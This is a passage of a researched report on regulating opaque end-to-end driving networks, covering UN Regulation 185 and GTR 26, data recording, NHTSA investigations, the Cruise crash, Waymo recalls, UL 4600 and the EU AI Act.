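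Ciuffo and colleagues describe three ways around this problem. A maker can simulate many scenarios and weight them by how often they occur, or replay recorded trips with the new software. Both depend on a realistic simulation. The third is to split a failure into independent failures that must happen together. If a camera system and a radar system each miss one pedestrian in 1,000, and their errors are independent, both miss the same pedestrian once in a million encounters. Engineers could then support the claim with several thousand tests of each system instead of about three million tests of the pair. This works only if the architecture gives good reason to expect independence. An end-to-end model has no obvious place to make this split, so its maker would have to add a separate system or rely on simulation.

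The guidance allows expert judgement where accident data are too coarse. It also warns that drivers in fatal crashes do not represent competent and careful drivers, so a manufacturer that compares its van with data from those crashes may be using too low a standard.

### Records, and what outsiders can see

Once a vehicle is in use, its system must record 17 kinds of event, such as emergency manoeuvres, collisions and failures. For each event, it stores the date, time, position, software version and, "as appropriate", the reason. A modular van could record that it braked for a pedestrian. An end-to-end van can easily record a broken camera, but the reason it braked suddenly may not exist as a separate value. The recording rules do not require camera images, so an investigator might know when and where the van braked but not what its cameras showed.

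Makers must also report certain safety problems within a month, and Ciuffo and colleagues expect them to have found the root cause by then. This comes closest to requiring makers to explain what caused a failure, but it appears in voluntary guidance. It may also be hard to meet for end-to-end models, since automated diagnosis in the NVIDIA pilot did no better than always guessing the most common cause.

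The documentation is mainly for the authority, though the operating manual also goes to owners and transport operators. The model results sheet attached to the certificate lists the test scenarios and the final judgement but not the hazard analysis. A passenger could therefore learn that the van passed a cut-in test but not how its maker had answered point 3.3.1.

Public information about actual vehicles mostly concerns trials. Germany's vehicle authority, the KBA, can issue these approvals for small series, according to its *EU type approvals for motor vehicles with a fully automated driving function*. The testing company TÜV SÜD can assess the safety concept and write the expert reports for it. But the industry association Bitkom complained in its *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026) that the move from trials to regular operation had stalled in Germany.

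Volkswagen's subsidiary Moia was carrying passengers in Hamburg in July 2026, with safety operators on board (Popa, *Volkswagen enters the robotaxi race with a shared shuttle service in Hamburg*, 2026). Series production of the driverless ID. Buzz AD van is due to start in 2027 (Walsroder Zeitung, *Diesen autonom fahrenden ID.Buzz will Volkswagen ab 2027 in Hannover bauen*, 2026). The Chinese company Momenta has a KBA permit to test robotaxis in cities across Germany (AEE Mobility, *Momenta Receives Nationwide L4 Testing Approval from the German KBA*). The KBA publishes a list of such permits, but a test permit is not a type approval and does not show how a maker has explained its network.

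## UN Regulation No. 185 and the global rules for automated driving

A company that sells a driverless van in the EU may have to prove its safety again under different rules to sell it in Japan or Canada. On 24 June 2026, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29), the UN body that sets international vehicle standards, approved two texts meant to reduce this problem, UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26 (GTR 26). They have largely the same technical content, and both are built around a safety case. The countries behind them have only begun to discuss what else to require when an end-to-end model drives the vehicle.

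### Which countries the two texts bind

The texts belong to different treaties. Inside Global Tech (2026), a blog by the law firm Covington, explains that, as a result, a UN Regulation binds the countries that apply it, while a GTR is a template, and each country decides whether and how to put it into national law.

| | UN Regulation No. 185 | GTR 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | 1958 Agreement | 1998 Agreement |
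| Parties include | European Union, Japan, South Korea | United States, China, Canada |
| Vehicles | Passenger, goods and light four-wheeled vehicles | Passenger and goods vehicles |
| Who reviews the safety case | A type approval authority | An assessor, depending on the country |
| Status in early December 2026 | Draft; parties can object until the end of January 2027 | In the treaty's registry since 24 June 2026 |

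According to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), twelve parties voted for GTR 26, including the United States, China, the European Union and Russia, while Albania, Azerbaijan and Tunisia abstained. A vote in favour does not oblige a country to adopt the rules unchanged. Each party should start the process of incorporating all or part of a GTR, or tell WP.29 in writing why it cannot, according to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026). So far, the United States is only updating its voluntary guidance.

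China has its own mandatory standard, GB 44721:2026. In January 2026, China's delegate told GRVA, the WP.29 working party on automated vehicles, that the corresponding national regulation was based on the draft GTR and added more detailed provisions.

According to the United Nations notice of 30 July 2026, No. 185 will enter into force unless more than one-fifth of the treaty's parties object within six months. It will take effect at the end of that period, except in countries that have objected or said they will not apply it from that date. This is later than the estimate of about a month in UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*.

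Countries that apply No. 185 recognise one another's approvals, so one authority's judgement of an opaque network can allow it onto roads in other countries. At the January meeting, Switzerland asked whether the draft's provisions on the competence of approval authorities also covered authorities that receive another country's approval. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) records the British delegate's reply that they covered only the authority that grants it. A country without machine-learning specialists would therefore have to trust that the granting authority had the necessary specialists.

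### How the four instruments fit together

Both texts combine a safety management system, three kinds of testing, a safety case and in-service monitoring. Suppose an end-to-end van has to give way to cyclists when it turns right. With invented figures, its maker might proceed as follows:

1. Under its safety management system, the maker appoints people to look for hazards, such as a cyclist hidden by a parked lorry, and decides who may release a new version of the network.
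2. Engineers test 20,000 right turns in simulation, 300 on a track with a dummy cyclist and 1,500 in city traffic.
3. In the safety case, they claim that the van gives way at least as well as a competent and careful driver. They argue that the tests cover the turns in the van's operational design domain, and attach the results as evidence.
4. After release, they find that several vans have braked late for cargo bikes. The maker reports this and retrains the network. It must then support its claim again, because the new weights may have changed how the van reacts to ordinary bicycles.

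The authority audits the management system, reviews the safety case and can run its own tests to confirm the results. Consumer Reports (2026), the US consumer organisation, supported requiring both a management system and a safety case, because a document written once goes out of date as the software changes. It also warned that, without independent assessment, safety cases could become "unreviewed self-attestations".

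No. 185 deals with that risk by giving the review to the approval authority, but GTR 26 has to work in countries without such an authority. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, an amendment in June 2026, shortly before the vote, replaced one reference to an "approval authority or its designated technical service" with a neutral reference to the assessment. The same safety case could therefore face a much more demanding reviewer in one country than in another.

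#### The competent and careful driver

Section 3.1 of the draft GTR required the system to perform at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver". The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers and suppliers in the United States, objected that the draft did not define this driver or specify how to demonstrate equivalence. Consumer Reports, which wants stricter rules than the industry does, made almost the same objection.

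The result can depend on which human driver the van is compared with. Suppose a cyclist appears while the van is travelling at 20 km/h, and a human driver would brake at 6 m/s². A driver who reacts in 0.75 seconds needs 6.7 metres to stop, while one who reacts in 1.5 seconds needs 10.9 metres. If the van needs 8 metres, it does worse than the first driver but better than the second.

A proposal for the official guidance leaves this choice to the manufacturer, which should explain how it determined and applied the concept. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the manufacturer may combine several approaches, and none is presumed better than another. The manufacturer's duty is to explain the standard it uses to judge the system, so an assessor can dispute the reaction time without knowing anything about the network.

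The draft also stated that the system's driving behaviour "shall not cause collisions". The Alliance for Automotive Innovation considered this unachievable because sensors can be blocked and other road users behave unpredictably. An advantage of the rule is that an authority can often apply it to an opaque controller, judging who caused a collision from speeds, positions and traffic law. The authority needs to understand the network's internal workings only to find out why the vehicle drove that way.

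#### Simulation and its limits

The draft regulated simulation in detail, including the qualifications of the people who work with the tools. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation called this too prescriptive and complained that the draft still set no threshold for "sufficient" validation. The June amendment added a requirement to document the scope of each set of simulation tools and identify its limitations.

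That duty matters more for end-to-end models than for modular ones. Engineers can test a programmed planner by giving it a list of simulated objects, such as a cyclist 12 metres away, but an end-to-end model needs realistic images from every camera. If the simulator does not reproduce how raindrops smear a lens, 20,000 successful simulated turns are weak evidence that the vehicle will turn safely on a wet evening. Neither the maker nor an assessor can explain how the network processes a raindrop, but the maker can document the simulator's limitation and the assessor can ask for more road tests in rain.

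#### Monitoring after release

Manufacturers must notify authorities promptly of critical occurrences, send short-term reports on significant and critical ones, and report periodically on broader trends. Industry and consumer groups disagreed about what should be reported. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation feared that a "medical attention" threshold would include a person who went to a pharmacy for a bandage, and that a "tow away" threshold would include cars with slight sensor damage. Consumer Reports wanted each report to include more context, such as whether the vehicle had left its operational design domain and the distance travelled under automated control, which is needed to calculate a crash rate.

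Crashes are rare, so regulators also want indicators that show danger earlier. In October 2026, the European Commission presented research on a data set with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, which GlobalAutoRegs (2026) summarises. The distance to the vehicle ahead ranked a randomly chosen crash as riskier than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving about 88 per cent of the time (a score of 0.883). The time to collision did so about 83 per cent of the time (0.832).

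Such an indicator is of limited use for single events. Suppose one stretch of driving in 100,000 ends in a crash, and the indicator flags 80 per cent of those stretches and 10 per cent of the rest. It would then flag about 10,000 harmless stretches for every crash. It could still show that a fleet has begun to follow other vehicles more closely since its last update, which would be a good reason to examine that update.

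### What the maker has to describe

Several provisions require the manufacturer to describe how the vehicle will behave. Paragraph 5.3.1.16 of GTR 26, as amended in June, covers the response to failures, including fallback operation, backup systems, the use of different kinds of system, and the removal of automated functions. Paragraph 5.3.1.14 covers the states the vehicle may end up in after a fallback. In September 2026, Canada proposed calling these "possible vehicle resting positions" and giving examples, such as stopped in lane or on the shoulder.

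The maker of an end-to-end van can write these descriptions from its design and test results. A July 2026 proposal for the guidance assesses a vehicle's failure to reach a safe state against the response the maker documented in the safety case. If the maker wrote that the van stops after losing two cameras, and a van drives on without them, an authority can use that description against the maker.

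The traceability of safety claims was another provision under discussion, and Canada submitted a paper on it in November 2025, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29 Regulatory Project* (2025). An assessor should be able to follow a claim in a safety case through the argument to the evidence. For the cyclist claim, that would mean reaching the individual test runs, the version of the network the engineers tested and the simulator they used. Tracing a claim through documents is much easier than getting a model to produce a chain of reasoning for its own answers, as Ladkin wanted.

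It is still a useful check on a learned controller. If the maker retrains the network but the claim about cyclists still points to tests of the old version, the assessor can see that the evidence is out of date.

#### The statement on artificial intelligence

The draft GTR also contained a statement on the use of AI. CLEPA, the European association of automotive suppliers, and OICA, the worldwide association of vehicle manufacturers, proposed a clarification to it in a paper that GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2025) dates to 19 December 2025, a month before GRVA adopted the draft. The drafting group put "end-to-end AI ADS" on its list of work for the next phase, so the statement did not settle how to treat end-to-end models.

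The Alliance for Automotive Innovation quoted another statement from the draft, that the rules should be "performance based and technology neutral". A van with a programmed planner and a van with an end-to-end model should therefore meet the same requirements. This helps a manufacturer whose network nobody can interpret, because the vehicle is judged on how it drives. But the same requirement can be much harder to check for one design than for the other, as with the EU's demand for a list of input variables.

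#### The guidance of November 2026

On 13 November 2026, GRVA submitted a guidance and interpretation document for both texts to WP.29, which plans to adopt it in March 2027. The document covers the whole process, from definitions and applications to the safety case and monitoring, and is meant to help authorities and manufacturers apply the rules consistently. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026), an earlier draft used a table to set the regulatory text beside explanations and examples, and introduced no new obligations. Manufacturers would therefore not have to follow a detailed example of how to document a neural network, though it could influence an assessor.

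Some of the changes proposed in July 2026 would also make the guidance on management systems easier to satisfy. One would delete the expectation that companies actively develop competence "through structured training" and look instead at whether training plans exist and are kept up to date. Another would replace a sentence about "effective communication channels" with one about whether such channels exist. An auditor can easily confirm that a training plan exists, but the plan is weak evidence that engineers can recognise a poor data set, which matters more for machine learning.

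In September 2026, the United Kingdom found that some requirements in No. 185 had no specific provisions for assessing them, and that some assessment provisions didn't correspond to any requirement. Authorities could handle these gaps differently even if they all followed the guidance.

### What the vehicle has to record

Under both texts, vehicles must carry a data storage system for automated driving, which keeps safety-relevant data for oversight. The drafters disagreed for some time about what it should store. In March 2025, the European Commission submitted a proposal on data storage for end-to-end systems. In February 2026, the Commission joined Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom in a proposal on the recording of "detected objects" and the precision of the data, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD* (2026).

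Detected objects are easy to record in a vehicle whose driving software has separate detection and planning modules. If the detector reports a cyclist 12 metres away on the right, the recorder stores that detection, and an investigator can later see whether an error came from the detector or the planner. An end-to-end model may never produce a list of detected objects to record.

The van's maker could train the network to produce an extra output that lists the objects in view. But this list might correctly include a cyclist even if the network does not take the cyclist into account when it plans the path. In the terms of TS 6254, the list would then support a justification for the van's behaviour without being part of the rationale.

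The maker could also store the camera images. One set of images from the eight cameras on the van in the previous section takes up about 29.5 megabytes at one byte per value. At ten sets a second, the 30 seconds around a crash would take up almost 9 gigabytes before compression, which is manageable for rare events. With the images and the right version of the network, investigators could rerun the van's decision, remove the parked lorry from the scene and see whether the path changed. This test would give much better evidence of a cause than a list of objects.

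Rerunning the network reproduces a decision only if the network gives the same output for the same input. A model that starts from random noise, as π0.5 does, would repeat its movement exactly only if the recorder had also stored the noise. Sensor timing and the state of the computer may matter too. A requirement to record everything needed to reproduce a decision would suit end-to-end models better than a requirement to list detected objects, and it would work even if nobody could interpret the network.

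### The working group on AI

Authorities reviewing a safety case for a neural network need to know what counts as good evidence. WP.29 discussed a draft resolution with guidance on AI in 2024, and in March 2025 the United Kingdom and Germany proposed an informal working group on the subject. According to their founding paper, in GlobalAutoRegs' *AI* (2025), manufacturers were already presenting vehicles in which AI performed safety-critical functions, but approval authorities and their technical services had no "frame of reference" for auditing how manufacturers had developed the AI.

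The group was to review existing standards and research, write guidance on best practice and advise WP.29 on whether to do more. The European Union insisted that this work should not rule out binding requirements later. The original one-year plan proved too ambitious, and WP.29 adopted revised terms of reference in March 2026. A year after the founding paper, the central problem of how approval authorities and technical services should assess AI was still open. Sweden supported the revised terms but pointed out that somebody still had to clarify this in the longer term.

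The group defines AI-based systems as connectionist systems, in practice neural networks, trained with machine-learning algorithms. Its catalogue divides 23 risks among five stages: specification, model design and training, data, verification, and monitoring in use. GlobalAutoRegs lists black-box behaviour among these risks, along with deliberately corrupted training data, insufficient test coverage and changes in road conditions after training.

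For each risk, the catalogue lists standards and frameworks that might help, such as ISO/PAS 8800, the EU's AI Act and a risk framework from NIST, the US standards institute. ISO/PAS 8800 would give an assessor little help with black-box behaviour, because it does not specify how far engineers must examine the inside of the network.

In June 2026, the group submitted a draft reference document to WP.29. The draft added seven risks that affect the whole life of a system, including insufficient documentation and traceability, and weak company governance. GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Reference Document for the use of Artificial Intelligence* describes the risk management practices as "illustrative". An authority could use them to prepare questions for a manufacturer, but could hardly refuse an approval because the manufacturer had followed a different practice.

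At the group's twelfth session, on 26 and 27 October 2026, the Netherlands made a more definite proposal, under which manufacturers would run an AI management system alongside their existing systems for safety, cybersecurity and software updates. It would cover data, model development, verification, control of changes and monitoring, and would follow standards such as ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and ISO/IEC 42001, a general standard for managing AI. GlobalAutoRegs reports that authorities would regulate AI through these processes, without requiring AI test procedures for particular products or a new approval for every model update.

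This would give auditors the frame of reference they lack, and they could apply it to any kind of network. The drawback is that a van that passed every cyclist test could behave differently after an update the authority never examined, and the proposal relies on the manufacturer to notice. Whether that is acceptable probably depends on how often auditors check the updates themselves as well as the procedure for making them.

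### End-to-end models and the second phase

An end-to-end model can also be used on the road with a human driver supervising it. UN Regulation No. 171 covers systems that steer, brake and accelerate under such supervision. The European Union version of the text says these systems "support – but do not replace" the driver. In January 2026, GRVA endorsed wider rules that permit previously restricted features. The European Transport Safety Council's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026) calls the resulting "Level 2++" technology risky.

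The driver serves as a safeguard here, much as the scanner does for a robot arm, but is less predictable. At 100 km/h, a car travels 56 metres in the two seconds a driver might need to notice a mistake and react. Drivers also have to guess when the system is about to fail, which is hard if it has handled similar situations well for months. A clear message about the next manoeuvre would help them more than an explanation of how the network works internally.

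No. 185 removes this safeguard while the automated system is driving. In October 2026, Japan proposed that the drafting group examine end-to-end systems separately. It acknowledged advantages such as flexible responses to traffic and less need for detailed maps. It was concerned that people can see little of how such systems decide, that their behaviour is hard to reproduce, and that investigators may not find the root cause of an accident. Japan wants the group to identify the issues, discuss possible requirements specific to end-to-end systems, and then consider amendments.

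Such requirements might conflict with the group's new mandate, which requires proposals to be technology neutral. The group could avoid the conflict by writing the requirements as results that any vehicle must achieve. For example, a rule that investigators must be able to reproduce a recorded decision would apply to every design, though makers of programmed planners would find it much easier to meet.

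The group also has to decide how to handle carmakers that buy their driving systems from other companies. The United Kingdom and its approval authority have explored approving such a system as a separate technical unit, as authorities already do for parts such as lamps. One independent audit could then serve several vehicle types. But the British paper also lists the risks that companies withhold information from one another and that legal responsibility becomes unclear. If the system contains a bought-in network, the carmaker would sign the vehicle's safety case but may never have seen the network's training data.

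The second phase begins with a meeting in The Hague on 7 December 2026, and the group must deliver its draft amendments by January 2029. Unless enough countries object to block No. 185, authorities will be able to approve end-to-end vehicles under the current text for about two years before WP.29 has to consider rules written with those vehicles in mind.

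## The United States: explanations demanded after a crash

In the United States, a company can put a driverless car on the road without explaining its driving system to any federal authority. Makers certify their own vehicles, and the federal safety standards cover equipment such as brakes, lights and windscreen wipers but not how well a computer drives. NHTSA asks for explanations when something goes wrong. Its questions can be more specific than the EU's type-approval rules because they concern decisions a car made on a particular day.

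### What NHTSA can ask

A standing order from NHTSA requires companies to report certain crashes of automated vehicles. In January 2026, one such report led NHTSA to open *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), an investigation into a robotaxi run by Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company. But the order covers crashes, so it can miss dangerous driving that hurts nobody. When Waymo's cars drove past stopped school buses in autumn 2025, media reports prompted NHTSA's investigation, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025).

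Once an investigation is open, the company has to answer questions. A letter to Waymo about the school buses, NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), probably comes as close to an explainability requirement as US federal practice gets. For each incident, NHTSA wanted:

- video from at least 30 seconds before the violation to at least 30 seconds after it;
- a rendering of the car's planned path alongside the paths it predicted for other road users;
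- a "brief explanation" of the decision-making that led to the violation, with extra views of perception and planning if the video did not make the behaviour "fully interpretable";
- the causal and contributing factors.

A company that doesn't answer fully risks a fine of up to $27,874 per violation per day.

These questions suit a system with separate parts. The maker of an end-to-end model could supply the video and the planned path, but its network may not predict paths for other road users. Its engineers could still write a brief explanation. NHTSA would need to know whether they had given the rationale or only a justification, as TS 6254 uses those terms, but without intermediate outputs it would have little to check the explanation against.

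### What a recall filing says about a trained model

A company that finds a safety defect has to recall the product and file a report. The report gives the number of vehicles, the estimated share that have the defect, a description of the defect and its risk, a chronology and the remedy. For a cracked brake hose, the share might be 2 per cent, and the description would identify the part. A defect in a trained model is present in every car that runs the same software, so Waymo reports the share as 100 per cent. With no broken part to identify, Waymo describes how the cars behave and how the remedy will change that behaviour.

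NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) concerns Waymo cars that might slow down but not stop for deep floodwater on faster roads. Waymo had no final remedy when it filed, so it restricted driving in bad weather and updated its maps. NHTSA replied by telling the company to amend the report to describe the remedy. Waymo could reduce the risk before changing the driving software because it owns the cars and decides where they go. A carmaker that had sold the same software to private owners would find that harder.

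### The Cruise collision of 2 October 2023

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian and threw her in front of a Cruise car, which ran over her, stopped, and then dragged her about six metres. Cruise (2024) later released a report by the engineering consultancy Exponent on the technical causes and another by the law firm Quinn Emanuel on how Cruise dealt with regulators. The times below are in seconds from the moment the Cruise car touched the pedestrian.

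| Time | What happened | What the car did |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | The pedestrian stepped onto the crossing against the signal | Predicted that she would clear its lane, and kept accelerating |
| −4.7 | She stopped in the next lane, in the Nissan's path | Did not consider that the Nissan might hit her |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hit her at 35 km/h | Drove on at 28 km/h and soon lost steady track of her |
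| −0.78 | She landed in the car's lane | Sped up slightly |
| −0.25 | She lay just ahead of the car | Detected that something occupied the road, and began to brake and steer |
| 0 | The car hit her at 30 km/h | Registered a side impact |
| 1.78 | The car stopped | Decided to pull over |
| 1.83 | The car moved off with her underneath | Reached 12 km/h |
| 8.8 | The car stopped for good | Had detected that one wheel was turning differently from the others |

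Exponent's engineers inspected the car, watched the camera footage and went frame by frame through the logs, which showed what the system had perceived, predicted and planned. They also read design documents, maintenance records and Cruise's analysis, and interviewed Cruise staff.

They could explain the second movement well. After a collision, the software selected a response based partly on its estimate of which side of the car had been hit. The estimate came from tracking data from just before impact, when the laser scanners detected only the pedestrian's raised leg. It wrongly placed her at the side of the car, so the software selected pulling over instead of an emergency stop. The car was already in the outermost lane, but a map error prevented the software from treating that position as a place to stop.

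Exponent could also rule out one plausible cause, the car's intermittent recognition of the pedestrian as a person. After a collision, the software treated every object that was not a vehicle as it would treat a pedestrian, so the label did not affect the car's response.

This is a rationale in the strict sense, and Exponent could find it because the system had separate parts that logged their outputs.

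The explanation is less complete for the system's learned behaviour. A deep-learning model predicted how other road users would move, and its predicted paths for the Nissan and the pedestrian pointed to a collision almost two seconds before the Nissan hit her. The Cruise car did not react to this prediction because its planning software checked each path against the car's own route but did not check the two paths against each other. The published report does not explain why the car lost track of the pedestrian after the Nissan hit her, and Cruise blacked out many pages of the analysis as confidential.

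#### Could the car have stopped?

Exponent wrote in its summary that the collision "may not have been avoidable", even if the system had reacted to the Nissan hitting the pedestrian. This is hard to reconcile with its own calculation that the car would have missed her if it had started to brake 0.78 seconds before contact. When the Nissan hit her, the car was still about 23 metres from the point of contact. At 28 km/h and a moderate braking rate of 5 m/s², it needed about 6 metres to stop, plus a little more for brake delay.

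The conclusion makes more sense for a human driver. Exponent assumes that people take two to three seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night and more than a second to brake, for a total of at least 3.1 seconds, and a driver would have had only 2.9. Koopman (2024) objects in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that the report switches between standards of comparison, and points out that the industry promotes its cars as having superhuman reactions. The UN rules, which refer to a "competent and careful" driver, leave a similar choice of standard open. Better logs would not settle the disagreement, because it is about what the car should have been able to do.

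Koopman also examines the car's earlier acceleration from 9 to 22 km/h, during the 2.6 seconds when the pedestrian was crossing its lane. The car sped up because its learned model predicted that she would clear the lane in time. The prediction was correct, but California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian on a crossing. Exponent found no hardware or software fault, so Koopman treats the failures as functional insufficiencies, the subject of ISO 21448.

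Exponent's report has other limits. Exponent relied on data from Cruise that it could not guarantee were complete, and it did not have time to evaluate every relevant part of the software. Cruise's safety culture was outside the report's scope.

#### What the regulators objected to

The regulators' main complaint was that Cruise had not fully disclosed the dragging, an issue unrelated to neural networks. On 3 October, Cruise briefed several authorities, intending to play a video that showed the dragging and let it "speak for itself". Connection problems interrupted the video in some meetings, and in those meetings nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging aloud, although more than 100 employees had been told of it by then. Cruise's first two written reports to NHTSA also omitted the dragging.

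On 24 October, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permit. The DMV said it had learned of the second movement only from another agency. Quinn Emanuel found no proof that Cruise meant to mislead anyone, but it was working for Cruise and General Motors and did not interview the regulators.

The DMV lacked a plain account of what the car did, which anyone who had watched the video could have given. Regulators who ask for explanations after a crash depend on the company's candour. They would depend on it less if they received the recordings directly.

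### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo relies heavily on learned models, and its December 2025 recall shows how a company explains a change in such a system. In the United States, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. Some of Waymo's cars stopped or slowed down for such buses but then drove on too early.

In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with NHTSA, Waymo describes a software feature that keeps its cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. On 20 August 2025, Waymo released an update that changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. After that, the software sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as being in the bus's way and moved it on to clear the road. By 17 November, Waymo had updated all 3,067 cars so that staying stopped took priority. Waymo left the form's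 field for the cause blank and gave this account under the description of the defect.

The account usefully identifies the release, the cars' mistaken judgement that they were in the way, and the rule that made them move in response. It does not explain why the new prediction method led to this mistake. The remedy doesn't depend on that explanation, since a car that makes the same mistake should now stay where it is. But it prevents only one of the ways the cars could pass a bus.

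On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus that was picking up children. According to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the NTSB, the federal accident investigator, the car then asked a remote assistant in Michigan whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five human drivers also passed the bus. The immediate cause was apparently the assistant's mistake, which no change to the car's priorities would have corrected, although the car had also failed to determine the answer without help.

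In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the remedy had worked. *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that the inquiry covers 2,895 cars and that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had updated them all. The Austin school district had documented 19 violations and Atlanta's schools another six. Waymo replied that it had received no school-bus citation since March 2026, according to *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026). That is encouraging, but a citation requires a witness or a camera, and schools were closed for the summer during part of that period.

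NHTSA and Waymo also define the problem differently. NHTSA asked about any case in which a car passed a school bus that was loading or unloading, whatever the reason. Waymo recalled its software for one kind of failure. It could therefore have fixed that defect while its cars kept passing buses for other reasons.

A later recall report was even less precise about the cause. In April 2026, six Waymo cars drove past closure signs into construction zones on freeways in Phoenix. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its operations dealt with closures. On 18 May, seven more cars entered closed lanes near San Francisco. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes such events to cars giving too much weight to other hazards "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone". The first would be a planning fault and the second a perception fault, but the report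 does not specify which occurred in each event. Waymo restricted freeway driving again until it could identify the root causes, began to install new software on 16 June, and returned to freeways on 25 June. Its remedy addresses both possible faults and makes cars slow down when they detect that they may be in a construction zone.

### UL 4600: an argument before release

UL 4600 is a US standard for the safety cases of autonomous vehicles and other products that work without human supervision. The standards organisation UL first published it in 2020, and Koopman led the work on the original draft. The developer makes its argument in a safety case before the product is in use, and an independent assessor checks the case. UL 4600 sets no pass mark for safety and prescribes no design. Much of it lists topics that the safety case must address, graded by how freely the developer may omit each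 one if it gives a reason.

Under UL 4600, a developer that uses machine learning has to argue that the network's design, training and testing are good enough for the job, that the data represent the conditions of use, and that the network copes with variation in its inputs. The developer also has to show that later changes to the network don't undermine this argument. In Waymo's August 2025 release, for example, a new way of predicting other road users changed how the cars behaved at school buses. A developer can meet these demands with evidence about its data and tests, and the standard does not require an interpretable model.

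The standard's most distinctive tool for an opaque controller is the safety performance indicator, a measurement with a threshold that the developer links to a specific claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is in doubt, and the developer has to correct the product or the safety argument.

Suppose a company claims that its cars pass a stopped school bus in no more than one encounter in 10,000. In this invented example, 3,000 cars each meet one such bus every school day, which makes 15,000 encounters a week, so the claim allows an average of 1.5 passes a week. If the passes are independent, six or more would happen by chance in about one week in 220. A week with six passes would therefore be strong evidence against the claim, even if nobody could explain the network and no child had been hurt.

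Indicators can also track the smaller claims that support a larger one. The company might claim that its remote assistants identify a bus's signals correctly 999 times in 1,000, and check a sample of their answers against the video. Such an indicator could have revealed a pattern of mistakes like the one in Austin before it led to many violations.

An indicator is reliable only if the count behind it is accurate. A car that fails to recognise a school bus will not log the encounter, so poor perception could make the fleet's own figures look better. The bus in the January incident in Austin carried cameras that film passing vehicles, which gave investigators a record independent of Waymo. The company also needs to count every encounter, including those that went well. NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each of its vehicles had encountered a stopped school bus.

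No federal rule requires anyone to use UL 4600. A developer may adopt the standard because a customer or insurer wants a safety case, or because the developer expects regulators to ask for one.

### California's permits and the federal proposals

States decide who may operate driverless cars on their roads, and California comes closest to requiring approval in advance. Its DMV issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and public use. The state's Public Utilities Commission decides whether a company may charge passengers. The DMV can also take a permit away, as it did with Cruise, and this can hurt a company more than a fine.

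The revised rules that the DMV released for comment in April 2025 require companies seeking to run driverless cars to submit a safety case. Under these rules, companies give part of the explanation before any crash, though they still choose how to argue that their networks are safe. Since July 2026, a separate state law has let police officers issue a notice to the company when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule. Unlike the federal reporting order, these notices can alert the DMV to dangerous driving that causes no crash.

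Most federal rulemaking aims to accommodate driverless cars. In its March 2026 report to Congress, NHTSA (2026) lists plans to adapt the standards for lights, wipers, defrosters and gear selection to vehicles without manual controls. It had already granted the robotaxi company Zoox the first exemption of its kind for American-built automated vehicles. None of the planned changes would require a maker to explain how its system drives. NHTSA was also finishing introductory research on the AI techniques in these systems and on ways to validate them.

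NHTSA has begun to consider safety cases, but only for voluntary guidance, which companies could ignore without breaking federal law. On 31 July 2026, a few months after seeking comments on the draft of GTR 26, it asked the public which topics the updated guidance should cover. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the possible chapters include safety cases, safety management systems, remote assistance, and data collection and reporting. The comment period runs until 31 July 2027, and NHTSA may extend it. The agency plans to release draft chapters one at a time.

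## The EU AI Act: what it requires and which robots it reaches

The European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is a general law on artificial intelligence. It sets requirements for AI systems classified as "high-risk", and several of these require the maker to provide information about the system before selling it. A maker could probably meet nearly all of them with a network that nobody can interpret. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, stopped the requirements from applying directly to machinery, and so to most robots. The European Commission must now write corresponding requirements into machinery law.

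The Act calls the maker of an AI system the provider. The *Article 86* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu defines a deployer as a person or organisation that uses the system under its authority, except in personal, non-professional activity. A company that runs robots in its warehouse is a deployer, but a family with a robot at home is not.

Suppose a warehouse robot contains two trained networks. A grasping policy moves the arm to pick up boxes, and a person detector stops the robot when someone comes near. This example illustrates what the requirements would mean for a learned controller, whether they apply directly or through machinery law.

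### Does Article 13 require explainability?

The European Commission's *Article 13* requires providers to make a high-risk system "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output". Providers must also supply instructions for use that state the system's purpose, its accuracy in tests, and any known circumstances that could reduce that accuracy or create a risk. Where applicable, the instructions also describe the system's ability to provide information "relevant to explain its output" and help deployers interpret that output.

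The person detector could meet these requirements fairly easily. Its output is either "person" or "no person", and a red light could show the warehouse staff which. The instructions might state that the detector finds 999 in 1,000 standing adults within five metres but only 970 in 1,000 crouching ones (these figures are invented), and that dust on the lens makes it less accurate. The staff would then know when not to rely on the detector, even though nobody could explain how the network recognises a person.

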